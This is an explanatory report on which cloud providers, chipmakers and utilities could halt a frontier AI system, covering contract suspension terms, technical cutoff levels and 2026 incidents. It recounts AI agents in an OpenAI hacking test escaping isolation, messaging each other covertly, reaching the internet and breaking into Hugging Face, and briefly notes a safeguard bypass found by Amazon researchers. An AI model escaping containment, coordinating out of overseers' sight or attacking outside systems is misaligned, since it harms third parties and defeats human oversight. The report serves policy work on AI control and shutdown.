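# Cloud providers, chipmakers and utilities as holders of AI shutdown power

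## Who supplies frontier AI, and what shutdown power is

Shutdown power is the ability to stop the training or running of a particular AI system. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, hold this power over their own systems. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of their suppliers hold it too. A frontier model needs tens of thousands of specialized chips, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city, and the developer often owns neither the chips nor the buildings. A cloud company, landlord or power utility could stop such a model even where no law gives it that task. Shutdown power that comes from controlling something the system needs is de facto shutdown power.

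Some researchers want to make part of this shutdown power a legal duty. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that firms supplying computing capacity should keep records on their largest AI customers, verify what those customers do and, in some cases, cut them off. It bases this role on those of airlines, which must deny boarding to certain passengers, and banks, which must help stop illicit flows of money. Its American case study relies on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so its legal argument is now more dated than its technical one.

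### The chain behind one running model

A chatbot relies on several organizations to answer a question. The question travels over a network to a data center, where a group of accelerators (chips built for AI calculations) runs it through the model's weights, the long list of numbers that training produced. The developer controls the weights. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators in use, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC manufactures them. A compute provider, meaning any firm that rents out computers for others to train or run AI on, operates the machines. It may be a hyperscaler, a very large general cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, or a neocloud, a younger firm such as CoreWeave that specializes in renting out AI chips, often in buildings it doesn't own. Telecom carriers connect the data center to the internet. A utility delivers the electricity,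 and a grid operator, in many places a separate body, balances supply and demand and can order large users to cut back.

These suppliers differ most in how soon a refusal to supply would take effect. If the foundry stopped deliveries, accelerators already installed would keep working, because a finished chip doesn't depend on the plant that made it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists a moratorium on chip production among the possible plans for a global halt. (All three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.) The paper notes that production is concentrated in a few dozen advanced plants, and that rival states could easily check that no new cutting-edge chips were leaving them. But a moratorium would slow the next generation of models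 rather than shut down current ones. The chip designer likewise can't shut down hardware it has already sold, unless it has kept a way to disable it remotely.

Suppliers further down the chain can act faster. A compute provider can stop a customer's machines in minutes. A network carrier can cut a public service off from its users about as quickly, though a training run in the data center may continue if its data is already there. A power cut stops the accelerators once the batteries and any on-site generators run out.

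Frontier AI rarely has a separate firm at every link in its supply chain. Google designs its own accelerators, builds data centers, rents out capacity through Google Cloud and trains the Gemini models. Amazon and Microsoft also do all four, but both matter more as hosts to other developers. Heim and colleagues pointed to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with both Amazon and Google. Meta trains its own models in its own data centers, and in 2024 Heim and colleagues classed it among the firms that keep most of their computing for themselves. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, trains its Grok models at sites it built around Memphis, where it has also run gas turbines to supply some of its own power.

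Google and Amazon also develop AI, so when either considers cutting off Anthropic, it is judging a competitor as well as a customer. When Google trains Gemini, it supplies its own computing, so no outside company has the shutdown power that a cloud provider normally has. Heim and colleagues saw this second problem and wanted their rules to cover computing that a firm supplies to itself, so that no developer could escape them by calling its use internal.

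### What counts as a halt

A halt means stopping the training or the running of a named AI system, or both. Halting a model may not stop the work of an AI agent, which uses a model to act on its own through software tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out that an agent consists of a model and a harness, the often very short program that connects the model to its tools and memory. If one company's model stops responding, the harness can call another company's model, including a Chinese one.

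Barnett and colleagues distinguish between restrictions on training, inference (running a finished model) and post-training (further training that adapts a finished model). They argue that once a dangerous model exists, limits on training matter less and control has to shift to inference. Inference can be divided further by who is running the model, because that determines which supplier would have to act.

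A large training run uses thousands of accelerators working in sync for weeks or months. The cluster's operator or its electricity supplier can interrupt the run. But the developer saves copies of the partly trained model along the way, so an interruption does little more than delay training unless someone also blocks access to those copies.

A developer's internal use is harder to single out. Developers run models that their customers never see, for writing code, doing research and testing what the models can do. For a compute provider, this is just more load from the same developer, and a carrier that blocked the developer's public website might not affect it at all. In practice, only the developer can easily single out one model from everything it runs. A compute provider would more likely have to stop whole clusters or the developer's whole account.

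A public service has more points of failure, since it needs the internet as well as the machines, but it also tends to have more suppliers. A developer may serve its model from several clouds and let those clouds sell access to it, so one supplier's refusal might only slow the service down. But the developer can withdraw the model everywhere with one decision.

Neither a developer nor its suppliers can shut down copies of a model that others hold. Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can then run on their own hardware. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, used such a model to investigate an attack on its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff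 then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. Only Hugging Face or its suppliers could have shut down that copy. Barnett and colleagues think it becomes very hard to prevent the use of dangerous weights once they have spread, so they emphasize security and limits on release beforehand.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, has said that shutting down AI in a single building or data center could be “trivially easy” because somebody could pull the plug, cut the power or block internet access. Stopping AI worldwide, he said, might mean going as far as shutting down the internet. Most cases that matter for policy fall between these extremes. “There's no single plug to pull,” as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* puts it, because the most capable systems run across many computers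 and sites.

### Five questions to ask of any supplier

Whether a particular supplier could bring about a useful halt depends on five things:

- Means: has it a physical or technical way to stop the system in the time that matters?
- Right: does a contract, its ownership of the equipment, a law or a court order entitle it to act?
- Knowledge: can it recognize that something is wrong, and tell which machines are involved?
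- Will: would it act, given what a halt would cost it and what it risks by doing nothing?
- Reach: how much of the system would stop, and how much else would stop with it?

A supplier will not halt an AI system if it lacks the means, knowledge or will. It can act without the right to do so, but at its own risk. Whether the halt is worthwhile then depends on its reach.

A cloud provider's shutdown power is clearest over a small AI company that uses no other cloud. Suppose the company trained a modest model on a few hundred rented accelerators, and stores the weights and serves its customers from the same account. The provider has the means to shut it down, because suspending the account stops the machines. Its contract probably gives it the right to do so on certain stated grounds. It would lose little revenue, so will is not much of an obstacle. If nobody has downloaded the weights, its reach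 is close to total.

Even cloud providers are limited mainly by how little they know about what their customers are doing. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers know who is paying and how much computing each customer uses, and could probably learn to tell training from inference. But without access to a customer's code and data, providers could not verify what data went into a model or whether the customer had run a particular safety test. A start-up whose model has begun to attack strangers' computers may therefore look to the provider much like a start-up with a popular product. The provider would need someone to report the attacks, most likely a victim.

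Shutdown from outside is hardest when a developer owns its data centers. There is no outside compute provider, so the developer itself controls the fastest and most precise switch. The chip vendor has already been paid, and the chips are running. The utility can cut power to a site, at least until on-site generation takes over, but it can see only how much power the site uses, not which model is running or what it is doing. The utility's right to act is also doubtful, because electricity contracts and tariffs deal with payment and grid stability, and it would be a stretch to apply them to the behavior of software.

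The largest obstacle may be that the people able to shut down a data center are unwilling to do it. Vermeer has observed, about AI companies with a rogue agent of their own, that shutting off a data center stops everything else in it and exposes the company to liability and angry customers. He argues that if the people in charge of the switch are not liable for failing to use it, using it may never be rational for them. This applies even more to a utility, which gains nothing from the model and would have to explain the outage. Shutting down one site would also have limited effect, because the developer probably keeps copies of the weights at several others and can restart the model there. In this case, outsiders can still withhold future chips, which works slowly, or cut power, which is a blunt measure.

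OpenAI and Anthropic fall between these cases because each rents from several large providers. A single provider could seriously damage either company but could not halt it completely.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a noncitizen counts as an export even inside the United States, so Anthropic could not have let its own foreign employees work on the models. The company said it had no choice but to disable both for all users. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, traced the government's decision to Amazon, whose cloud division is one of Anthropic's main partners and suppliers. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had discussed it with the White House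 by telephone.

Amazon helped set off this halt without shutting off any servers, because it had knowledge that others lacked and the government had the authority to act on it. Whether that knowledge justified the halt is disputed. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's findings, judged the technique simple and said that any attempt to fix it would only make the model less useful to defenders. About 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that other available models could do similar work. Moussouris was not a disinterested reviewer, since Anthropic had brought her in, but the number of signatories from other companies makes her view hard to dismiss.

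In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and behavior of AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company had never intended to release. The agents reached the internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, removed the intruder's foothold, replaced the stolen credentials and disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI was alerted on July 19 by activity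 inside its own network and began stopping the tests. On July 20, the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads of that model family by July 23, but it then found one more version still running and stopped it on July 29. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so these containment dates come only from OpenAI.

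OpenAI's account of the response does not show that any cloud, chip or power company stopped the agents. OpenAI credits its staff, the security firm CrowdStrike, and JFrog, which makes the package-storage software that the agents had exploited and worked with OpenAI on patches. The agents did use cloud suppliers' services, however. They gained administrator control of a cluster on a managed cloud service that OpenAI used for research. From July 9, they also used an application on Modal, a cloud platform for AI workloads, as a launchpad. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Fortune (2026) that a customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet. Modal said in a note that nobody had compromised its platform, and did not report shutting anything off.

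Modal could presumably have suspended its customer, but the agents would have lost only one relay and kept running in OpenAI's test environment. The company that hosted OpenAI's research cluster could have shut down much more, but it would most likely have seen only heavy use of its machines, which is normal for a very large customer.

OpenAI had the access and information that a supplier lacks, and it was still slow to respond. One of its teams noticed the agents' messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 an alert led responders to the hacking tests, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out the server they were using to communicate. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7, one day before the agents got out again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that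 the people who led the July 5 response did not know about the message exchange or grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, describing warnings that the company missed and failed to act on.

A developer can have a working shutdown switch and not use it, which is a reason to want someone else to have one too. But OpenAI failed to recognize what it was seeing, and an outside provider with much less information would probably have done worse.

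The incident has at least pushed developers to improve their means of stopping their own systems. Under OpenAI's new procedure, an automated monitor alerts staff to dangerous behavior, and if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. In Congress, members of both parties have introduced bills that would require developers to keep the ability to suspend their systems. That requirement could be hard to meet, since at the end of August OpenAI was still developing the tools to find and stop a given kind of test everywhere in the company.

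## What cloud contracts allow

A cloud provider's right to halt a customer's AI system comes mainly from its contract with that customer. The most important term is the suspension clause, which lets the provider stop service at once on stated grounds. Termination ends the contract and usually takes longer. Most customers accept the provider's standard terms, which give it wide power to do both. The largest AI developers negotiate their own terms, which may leave the provider little of that power, as CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI does.

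### Amazon's standard terms

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, applies its standard Customer Agreement to anyone who clicks to accept it or starts using the services (AWS, 2026). Under the version of June 1, 2026, AWS may suspend all or part of a customer's service immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or any third party. It may do the same if that use could harm other customers' systems, expose AWS or anyone else to liability, or be fraudulent. AWS may also suspend service for unpaid bills, insolvency or any material breach of the agreement. It must notify the customer, but an email counts as received when AWS sends it.

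The words “any third party” are the useful ones for halting an AI. Suppose a start-up's agent is breaking into a hospital's computers from machines the start-up rents from AWS. AWS may suspend the start-up's service because the hospital is a third party, even though AWS's own systems are safe. The start-up can't object that nobody told the agent to do this, because a customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, authorized or not. AWS may also suspend only part of the service, which would let it cut off the agent's machines and leave the start-up's website running.

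AWS needs a reasonable basis for its decision, but this may be hard to get because AWS promises not to look at customers' content except to run the service or comply with the law.

A model that looks dangerous but hasn't attacked anyone is a harder case. AWS might argue that hosting it "could" expose someone to liability, which is a low standard to meet. Even without that argument, AWS may terminate the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. It may also terminate immediately if a ground for suspension can't be remedied, or if the customer hasn't remedied it within 30 days.

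AWS can also terminate immediately “in order to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities.” This covers cut-offs that sanctions or export law requires. But a request need not be an order, so on the plain wording, a letter from an agency that has no power to compel AWS could be enough.

Termination could also do more damage than suspension. After an ordinary termination, AWS leaves the customer's content in place for 30 days and lets the customer retrieve it after paying any outstanding bills. AWS makes no such promise when it terminates for cause or at a government's request. A start-up that kept the only copy of its model's weights on AWS could lose the model permanently.

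AWS risks little if it gets any of this wrong. It accepts no liability for the unavailability of its services or for a customer's lost profits, revenue or customers. Any other claim is limited to what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. Customers of AWS's main American company must usually take disputes to arbitration, and courts can do little to review the result. For customers in the European Union, the liability limits don't cover gross negligence or willful misconduct.

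However, none of these powers obliges the provider to act. AWS "may" suspend the start-up whose agent is attacking a hospital, but doing nothing would not breach its agreement with the start-up. AWS can also change the agreement by posting a new version on its website, so it could add a clause about dangerous AI without negotiating.

### What the largest customers negotiate

Frontier developers probably don't accept these terms unchanged. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A developer would be unlikely to commit that much for ten years to a supplier that could end the contract on 30 days' notice. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), citing the trade publication Data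 Center Dynamics, reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancelable, except for serious breaches that go uncorrected. But a provider that can't cancel a contract may still be able to suspend service under it, and the reported terms don't show whether Amazon kept its standard suspension clause.

Two contracts that CoreWeave filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, give much more detail. CoreWeave blacked out many of the time limits and amounts, but the main clauses are readable.

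The older one, CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, dates from December 2023 and is fairly close to a standard cloud contract. CoreWeave may suspend Meta's service at any time, in its "sole discretion," for emergency maintenance, to protect its own systems or its suppliers' systems, or to comply with a court or government demand. Sole discretion is a looser test than AWS's reasonable determination, but the security ground is narrower than AWS's because it doesn't cover third parties in general. If one of Meta's agents attacked an unrelated hospital while CoreWeave's network stayed safe, this clause would not obviously apply.

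CoreWeave would then have to terminate for breach, which is slower. The contract forbids Meta to use the service illegally, and any violation of CoreWeave's acceptable use policy (its rules on what customers may do with the machines) is a breach. If a breach is material, CoreWeave may give notice and terminate if Meta hasn't fixed it by the end of a cure period, whose length CoreWeave redacted. Meta would owe the fees for the rest of the term, less whatever CoreWeave earned by selling the machines or renting them to somebody else. So CoreWeave could end the contract over a material breach without losing most of the income, if Meta paid.

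CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which Sam Altman signed in May 2025, starts from the opposite rule. CoreWeave may not suspend OpenAI's service “at any time for any reason,” apart from a short list of exceptions:

- a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires suspension
- a legally binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave
- an outage that both companies have agreed on, or one that OpenAI has requested
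- an event beyond CoreWeave's control, such as a war or a power failure
- undisputed bills that OpenAI leaves unpaid after a warning

The list doesn't include security or harm to other people. Even when an order requires suspension, CoreWeave must tell OpenAI immediately if the law allows, help with any challenge OpenAI brings against the order, and restore service as soon as reasonably possible.

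Under the acceptable use clause, OpenAI has to follow CoreWeave's policy. But if OpenAI or its users break the policy or use the machines unlawfully, CoreWeave's only remedy is an indemnity, which requires OpenAI to pay claims that outsiders bring against CoreWeave. The contract expressly bars CoreWeave from terminating over such use. If an OpenAI model ran a criminal hacking campaign from CoreWeave's data centers, CoreWeave would have no contractual right to stop it, though OpenAI would have to cover the resulting lawsuits against CoreWeave.

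CoreWeave might still have a legal way out. It promises in the same contract to obey the law, so it could argue that it had to stop service once continuing would make it an accomplice. A court might well accept this argument, but CoreWeave would have to act without a clear right to stop service.

CoreWeave did not file the text of its acceptable use policy with the OpenAI contract. That text could in principle contain a stronger suspension power, since order forms and exhibits prevail over the main text where they conflict. The bar on terminating for misuse seems unaffected, because it applies whatever the rest of the agreement says.

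CoreWeave may terminate for other material breaches, but the process is slow. OpenAI gets a cure period, which is extended if it is making its best efforts to fix the breach. After termination, CoreWeave must normally keep the service running through a transition period, with at least two weeks' warning before it ends. These protections are sensible for a company that would otherwise have to move a huge workload overnight, but they make termination nearly useless as a way to force a halt.

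The contract also bars CoreWeave from looking at OpenAI's data unless the law requires it, and lets it collect only operating statistics such as uptime, capacity use and security events. It allows OpenAI to try to break into CoreWeave's systems as a security test, and to do malware research on them, if OpenAI hands over the results. CoreWeave staff who noticed an OpenAI agent attacking their network might reasonably take it for a permitted test.

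Two contracts with different customers can't establish a trend. OpenAI may have had more bargaining power in 2025 than Meta did in 2023, or cared more about these terms. But a provider agreed to them with one of the developers whose systems most worry people, so standard cloud terms are a poor guide to what could happen in a frontier AI emergency.

### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

Elon Musk has claimed a much stronger right over another frontier developer. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that belongs to Musk's SpaceX and holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The deal soon grew to include capacity at a second site, Colossus II. SpaceX disclosed the terms on May 20 in the prospectus for its planned public share sale. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either party can terminate on 90 days' notice, according to the passage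 quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total in its title.

Eight days later, Musk described a shorter commitment. In a post reproduced in NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026), he wrote that SpaceX had leased Colossus for 180 days, not for years, with 90 days' notice for cancellation by either side “thereafter,” and that SpaceX had asked for the short term. The reason he gave for possibly taking the capacity back was commercial and unrelated to safety. According to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*, he said SpaceX might need it “if compute gets super tight,” but promised Anthropic “a reasonable off-ramp.”

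SpaceX's amended prospectus, quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, allowed either party to give notice after three months. With the 90-day notice period, the lease could end after roughly 180 days. Musk's post, read literally, would have guaranteed Anthropic about nine months, but he was probably describing the earliest date the lease could end.

Musk has also claimed that SpaceX can "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. No such right is known to be in the contract, and the terms quoted from both companies' filings include the 90-day exit but nothing about harm. SpaceX also argued against publishing the agreements. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's comparison of the filings, recounts that SEC staff asked SpaceX on May 29 what consideration it had given to filing them. SpaceX answered on June 1 that it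 didn't have to, because its business didn't substantially depend on them.

After the initial period, SpaceX can end the lease for any reason, including a fear that Claude is dangerous, if it waits 90 days. A harm clause would therefore add less than Musk's phrase suggests, and would matter only if it let SpaceX act faster or during the initial period. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic, so a loosely worded clause would raise the question of whether a competitor's owner should hold that power.

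In its letter to the SEC, SpaceX suggested that ending the lease would do it little harm. Either party could leave “without adverse contractual consequences,” and computing capacity was so scarce that SpaceX could easily find other customers or use the machines for its own models. SpaceX had an interest in saying so, because it would have had to file the contract publicly if it substantially depended on it. Its later accounts make the claim harder to believe. In the third quarter of 2026, an unnamed “Customer B” supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5 billion. SpaceX might well find another customer, but it would have to replace about a third of its revenue. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that Customer B was Anthropic, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) notes.

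The two companies have since enlarged the lease and postponed the earliest date on which either can leave. Anthropic's prospectus of October 26 puts the price at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The total could reach $120.5 billion by 2029 if neither side leaves early. There are now several agreements, with initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Either party can give 90 days' notice only after those periods end, so the first agreement could end in April 2027 and the second in late May or June, depending on the exact dates. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that under the June terms, SpaceX could have given notice in August 2026 and left by early November.

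As of November 17, Infobae knew of no cancellation notice. An unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts had circulated on X, claiming that the contract would not run past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite.

### The same attack under four contracts

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents finished breaking in within five days of reaching the internet, which suggests that a provider would have to act within days. If a similar attack came from rented machines, the provider's rights would vary widely with the contract.

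| Contract | Attack on the provider's own systems | Attack on an outside company | Government request without legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS standard terms | Immediate suspension | Immediate suspension | Immediate termination |
| CoreWeave and Meta | Immediate suspension | Notice of breach, then termination if Meta doesn't cure it | No clear right to suspend |
| CoreWeave and OpenAI | Suspension only on a binding order or at OpenAI's request | Suspension only on a binding order or at OpenAI's request | No right to suspend |
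| SpaceX and Anthropic (disclosed terms) | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 at the earliest | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 at the earliest | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 at the earliest |

Only AWS's terms would clearly let the host stop an attack on an outsider within those few days without an official order. CoreWeave could act as fast against Meta if the agents also threatened CoreWeave's own network. Such a threat is quite plausible, since the agents in July took control of a cluster on a cloud service that OpenAI used. SpaceX may have emergency powers that neither company has disclosed, but 90 days is about 18 times as long as the agents needed.

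### What a suspension would cost

Even a provider with a clear right to suspend service has to consider the fees it would lose if the customer stopped paying. At the original SpaceX price of $1.25 billion a month, it would lose about $42 million a day, or nearly $600 million over two weeks. At the later price of $3.1 billion a month, it would lose about $103 million a day, or more than $1.4 billion over two weeks.

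Whether a suspended customer stops paying depends on the contract. AWS may bill customers for charges they incur while suspended. CoreWeave can't charge OpenAI for services it doesn't provide, unless an official order caused the suspension and OpenAI's own breach was the sole reason for it.

The larger risk comes from a suspension that a court or arbitrator later finds wrongful. If a customer on AWS's standard terms had paid $1.25 billion in each of the previous 12 months, the cap on its damages would be $15 billion. But the customer might recover very little, because the agreement separately excludes damages for unavailability and lost revenue, which are most of what an AI company would lose.

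OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave also caps liability, at an amount CoreWeave redacted, and excludes lost revenue. Neither limit protects a party that commits willful misconduct or gross negligence. If a court treated a deliberate, unauthorized suspension as either, CoreWeave could owe OpenAI for lost revenue.

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day. If a wrongful suspension cost a developer of that size a third of its sales, and the contract had the same exceptions as OpenAI's, the developer's claim for lost revenue would grow by about $42 million a day. This would roughly double the provider's losses, since it would already be losing about that much in fees at the original SpaceX price. If sales stopped entirely, the claim would grow by about $127 million a day.

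A court might not regard an honest attempt to stop an attack as misconduct. The contract's liability limits would then apply, and the provider would owe much less. But the provider would have to decide whether to suspend long before it knew how a court would rule.

A provider that leaves the machines running has some protection. Under AWS's standard terms, the customer must cover claims that outsiders bring over its use of the service. OpenAI owes CoreWeave a similar indemnity, which has no cap for unlawful use or violations of the acceptable use policy. An indemnity can't repair a provider's reputation or protect it from prosecution, and it is worth only as much as the customer can pay. Still, CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI makes it cheaper to keep an attacking system online than to risk shutting it down on its own judgment.

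The safest way for CoreWeave to stop OpenAI would be to take its evidence to a court or regulator and ask for a binding order. If it got one, CoreWeave could suspend the service without breaching the contract, although it would have to help OpenAI challenge a court's order if OpenAI wanted to. The attack would continue while the court or regulator decided.

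## What a cloud operator can stop

A cloud operator can switch off anything that runs on its machines, usually within minutes and regardless of what its contract allows. But it seldom knows which of a customer's machines run a dangerous system, so it has to choose between shutting down a few machines, which may miss the system, and shutting down many, which stops a lot of other work. The largest developers also rent from several operators, so if one operator shuts them off, part of their capacity keeps running.

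### From one credential to a whole building

An operator can cut a customer off at six levels. The table gives rough estimates of how long each cutoff takes once the operator has decided what to stop. Making that decision will normally take longer.

| What the operator cuts | Time to take effect | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials or account access | Seconds to minutes | Other programs that log in with the same identity |
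| Virtual machines | Seconds to minutes | Everything else on those machines |
| Network links | Seconds to minutes | Websites, backups and monitoring that use the same links |
| Storage or encryption keys | Minutes, for anything not already loaded | Every service that needs the same files |
| A whole cluster | Minutes | All the models and experiments on it |
| Power to a building | Seconds, once staff reach the breakers | Every customer in the building |

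Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens a program uses to prove its identity to the cloud. Suppose again that a start-up's agent is attacking a hospital. If the start-up gave the agent its own identity, someone can withdraw that identity without disrupting the rest of the business. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends this approach in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. On a platform such as Bedrock, Amazon's service for building with AI models, a company can assign each agent an identity and revoke its access to particular resources. At its 2026 re:Invent conference, AWS announced a product that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026).

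Withdrawing an agent's credentials stops it from making new requests to the cloud. It may not stop a program that is already running, because a machine doesn't have to log in again to keep calculating. Some tokens also stay valid for hours unless the operator blocks them separately. To be certain of stopping the agent, the operator has to stop the machine.

How a cloud operator stops a customer's workload depends on what the customer rents. A virtual machine is a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. The operator can shut it down without the customer's help, using the hypervisor, which is the operator's own software running underneath the virtual machine. The operator can often copy the virtual machine's disk for investigators too. With bare-metal rental, the customer gets the entire server and installs its own operating system, so the operator has no hypervisor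 to use. The operator still has cruder options. It can turn the server off through its management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard, or disconnect it at the network switch. The difference matters less for large AI jobs, because a virtual machine built for them often takes up a whole server anyway.

A large AI cluster usually has two networks. One connects the machines to storage and the internet, and the other connects the accelerators to each other. Cutting off the internet would stop the attack on the hospital while preserving the evidence in the machines' memory, but it might do little to a training run. Cutting the links between accelerators would stop the run almost at once, because the accelerators constantly exchange results and can't continue alone.

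The operator can also block machines from reading a model's stored weights. If the weights are encrypted and the operator manages the key, disabling the key has the same effect. Some customers keep their keys outside the cloud, but the operator can still block access to the encrypted files. These measures don't stop a model whose weights are already in the accelerators' memory, so they are useful mainly after a shutdown, to prevent a restart from the same files. Disabling a key is reversible, but deleting it destroys the model if no other copy exists.

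When the customer is a frontier developer, the whole cluster may be the smallest unit the operator can confidently identify. Such a cluster often has just one customer, so halting it wouldn't directly affect others. But it could stop the developer's safety research and public chatbot along with the dangerous system.

Cutting power to a whole building is a cloud operator's least selective option. The operator can do this faster than a utility can from outside, by opening the breakers between the batteries and the servers. But every customer in the building loses service, and staff may need hours or days to restore everything. If the targeted customer's work also runs in the operator's other buildings, it will continue there unless the operator suspends the customer's account.

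Operators can target a model much more precisely when they sell access to it themselves, as AWS does through Bedrock. They can then identify every request for that model and refuse it without blocking any other model. This wouldn't affect copies that the developer runs on machines it rents directly.

### How much damage a halt would do

The main objection to broad halts is the damage they do to everyone else. *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar article by a data executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that large organizations run thousands of models, agents and outside services on shared infrastructure, so shutting it all down because of one agent could cause more harm than the agent did. This is a good argument against cutting off a building or a large company's whole account, but a weak one against stopping one machine.

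The same article argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented this year's incidents, which it attributes to bad configuration and poor monitoring. That is probably true, but the purpose of a shutdown is to limit the damage after prevention has failed. There may be time to do so, since five days passed between OpenAI's agents reaching the internet and finishing their break-in at Hugging Face.

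Stopping a system also can't undo what it has already done. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel that payment, so the business has to check whether it went through. A cloud operator could do little to help, because the instruction has left its machines.

On August 20, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim advice for organizations that build or run AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC advised them to make sure they can stop an agent immediately, including by restricting its network access and its communications with the infrastructure that runs the model. Both restrictions can be necessary because the agent's program and its model may run on different machines,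 perhaps at different companies. Without the model, the program gets no new instructions, but commands it has already issued may continue to run until someone also cuts its network access.

The NCSC also recommends keeping the agent, its supporting systems and the model separate where possible. An operator could then isolate one agent while the model kept serving other users, which would make a halt less destructive. The NCSC advises giving each agent narrow, short-lived credentials and making a named person responsible for it.

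Organizations should also make it as easy as possible for others to tell where an agent's activity comes from, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. This would help the victims of an attack. If Hugging Face had known whose agents were attacking it in July, it could have called OpenAI, or OpenAI's cloud provider, days earlier. But this works only if the agents' traffic identifies its source, and the July agents reached the internet by a route that OpenAI hadn't planned for.

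Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, thinks the debate puts too much weight on emergency shutdowns. In an essay published on November 23, 2026, he compared them to a car's emergency brake, a last resort for drivers who normally rely on the ordinary brakes and steering. He would instead build systems “so that outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them,” according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*. He thinks an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. TechRadar's *Get the foundation right* (2026) reports that he likened models to water finding any crack in a foundation, because they pursue their objective through any gap in their boundaries.

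Garman is right that good boundaries do more than a good off switch. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned after the summer's incidents that detecting problems after they happen would not be enough. But Garman also has a commercial interest, since AWS announced new controls for agents at its conference the following week. His own comparison supports having both boundaries and an off switch, because a car needs its emergency brake when its other brakes fail.

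His approach also fits some AWS customers better than others. A bank that builds an agent with AWS's tools can confine it with AWS's permissions, but a frontier developer that rents thousands of machines and builds its own test environment on them designs most of the boundaries itself. If those boundaries fail, the cloud operator has only the blunter controls and little idea of what is running.

### What a provider can know

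Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for compute providers in 2024, and each needs a different amount of knowledge:

- A securer protects models and data centers from theft and attack.
- A record keeper stores high-level data on who used how much computing, which can help investigators trace an incident to a customer.
- A verifier checks who customers are and whether some of what they report is true.
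- An enforcer restricts service to customers who break the rules. One of the examples is disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm.

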